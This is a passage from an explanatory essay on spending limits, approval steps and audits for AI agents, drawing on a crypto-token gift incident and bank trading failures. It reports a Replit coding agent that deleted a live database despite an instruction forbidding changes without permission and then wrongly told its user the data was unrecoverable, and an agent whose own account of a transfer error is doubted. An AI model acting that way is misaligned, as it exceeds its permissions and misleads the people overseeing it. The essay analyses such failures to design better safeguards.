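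The size of the loss depends on how the tokens are valued. They were worth about $250,000 at the market price when the agent sent them and $442,000 at the later peak. The recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes and received about $40,000, because such a large sale pushed the price down. The agent could not have sold them for $250,000 either, so that figure probably overstates its loss.

The cause is uncertain. One user on X suggested that the agent had misread a response from another program and mistaken millions of tokens for thousands. If so, it may have meant to send 53,000 tokens, worth about $250 at the time, fairly close to the amount requested. The agent instead posted that it had tried to send four dollars, but a language model's later account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what went wrong.

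A limit of $500 per transfer would probably have prevented the loss while still allowing a gift of the requested size. The wallet would have to calculate the value from the transaction itself, because an agent that misread the amount by a factor of 1,000 could report a $250,000 transfer as $250. A second limit, such as 1% of the wallet's tokens per transfer, would not depend on a price.

Requiring human approval for gifts above $500 would also have taken little work, provided that large gifts were rare. A later audit could not have recovered the tokens, because the recipient had sold them within minutes.

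ITC.ua does not mention any new limit after the incident. The agent kept giving users tokens worth about $500 for completing tasks, but asked for photo or video proof. Pash advised other developers not to restrict their agents or tell them what they can't do, because he wanted agents with personality. A wallet limit is compatible with that aim, because it does not have to appear in the prompt and would not have stopped the agent from joking with the user or sending $350.

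ITC.ua also reports that an error in code from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 cost the cryptocurrency protocol Moonwell almost $1.8 million. A limit on an agent's wallet would not have prevented this loss, because the mistake was in the model's code and not in a payment it made.

In one case outside finance, the only control on an agent was an instruction. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to make any changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

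Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation replaces an advisory rule with a hard limit, as long as the agent has no credential for the live database. It would very probably have prevented the deletion, but it adds a step whenever a developer wants to move a legitimate change to the live application.

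Requiring approval for deletions could also have worked, if the database had enforced the requirement. An earlier audit of permissions might have revealed that the agent could delete live data.

### Losses that never became cases

Regulators and journalists write about these events because a control failed. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on baskets for nine years before the London incident. If that block stopped a similar mistake in 2016, the trader probably corrected the order and nobody outside the bank heard about it. London's hard blocks stopped $248 billion, but this became public only because other controls failed.

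The cases also do not show how often such failures occur. Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012, so it must have processed an enormous number of orders without a comparable disaster. We cannot estimate the failure rate of its controls from one incident, let alone that of an AI agent. The case reports also do not include the number of legitimate orders that a tighter limit would have refused.

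After a loss, the missing rule looks more obvious than it was beforehand. In March 2021, Citigroup gave the Prudential Regulation Authority a self-assessment of its trading controls that led to 59 planned improvements. It would have been hard to predict which weakness would cost the bank $48 million the following year. A firm that adds a rule only after each loss may also repeat Knight's mistake of fixing one system while leaving others exposed.

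The official accounts have their own bias towards deficient controls, because the SEC and the British regulators had to establish that a firm had broken particular rules. Both firms settled, and Citigroup received a 30% discount on its fines for doing so. The detailed timelines are still good evidence of what happened, but any claim that one missing control would have prevented the whole incident deserves more caution, because that is true only if staff would have set the control correctly and left it switched on.

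A company can learn from failures that never become public if it records them. The Prudential Regulation Authority wanted Citigroup to use its past incidents and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first. For an invoice agent, near misses would include improper payments that a limit blocked or a manager rejected.
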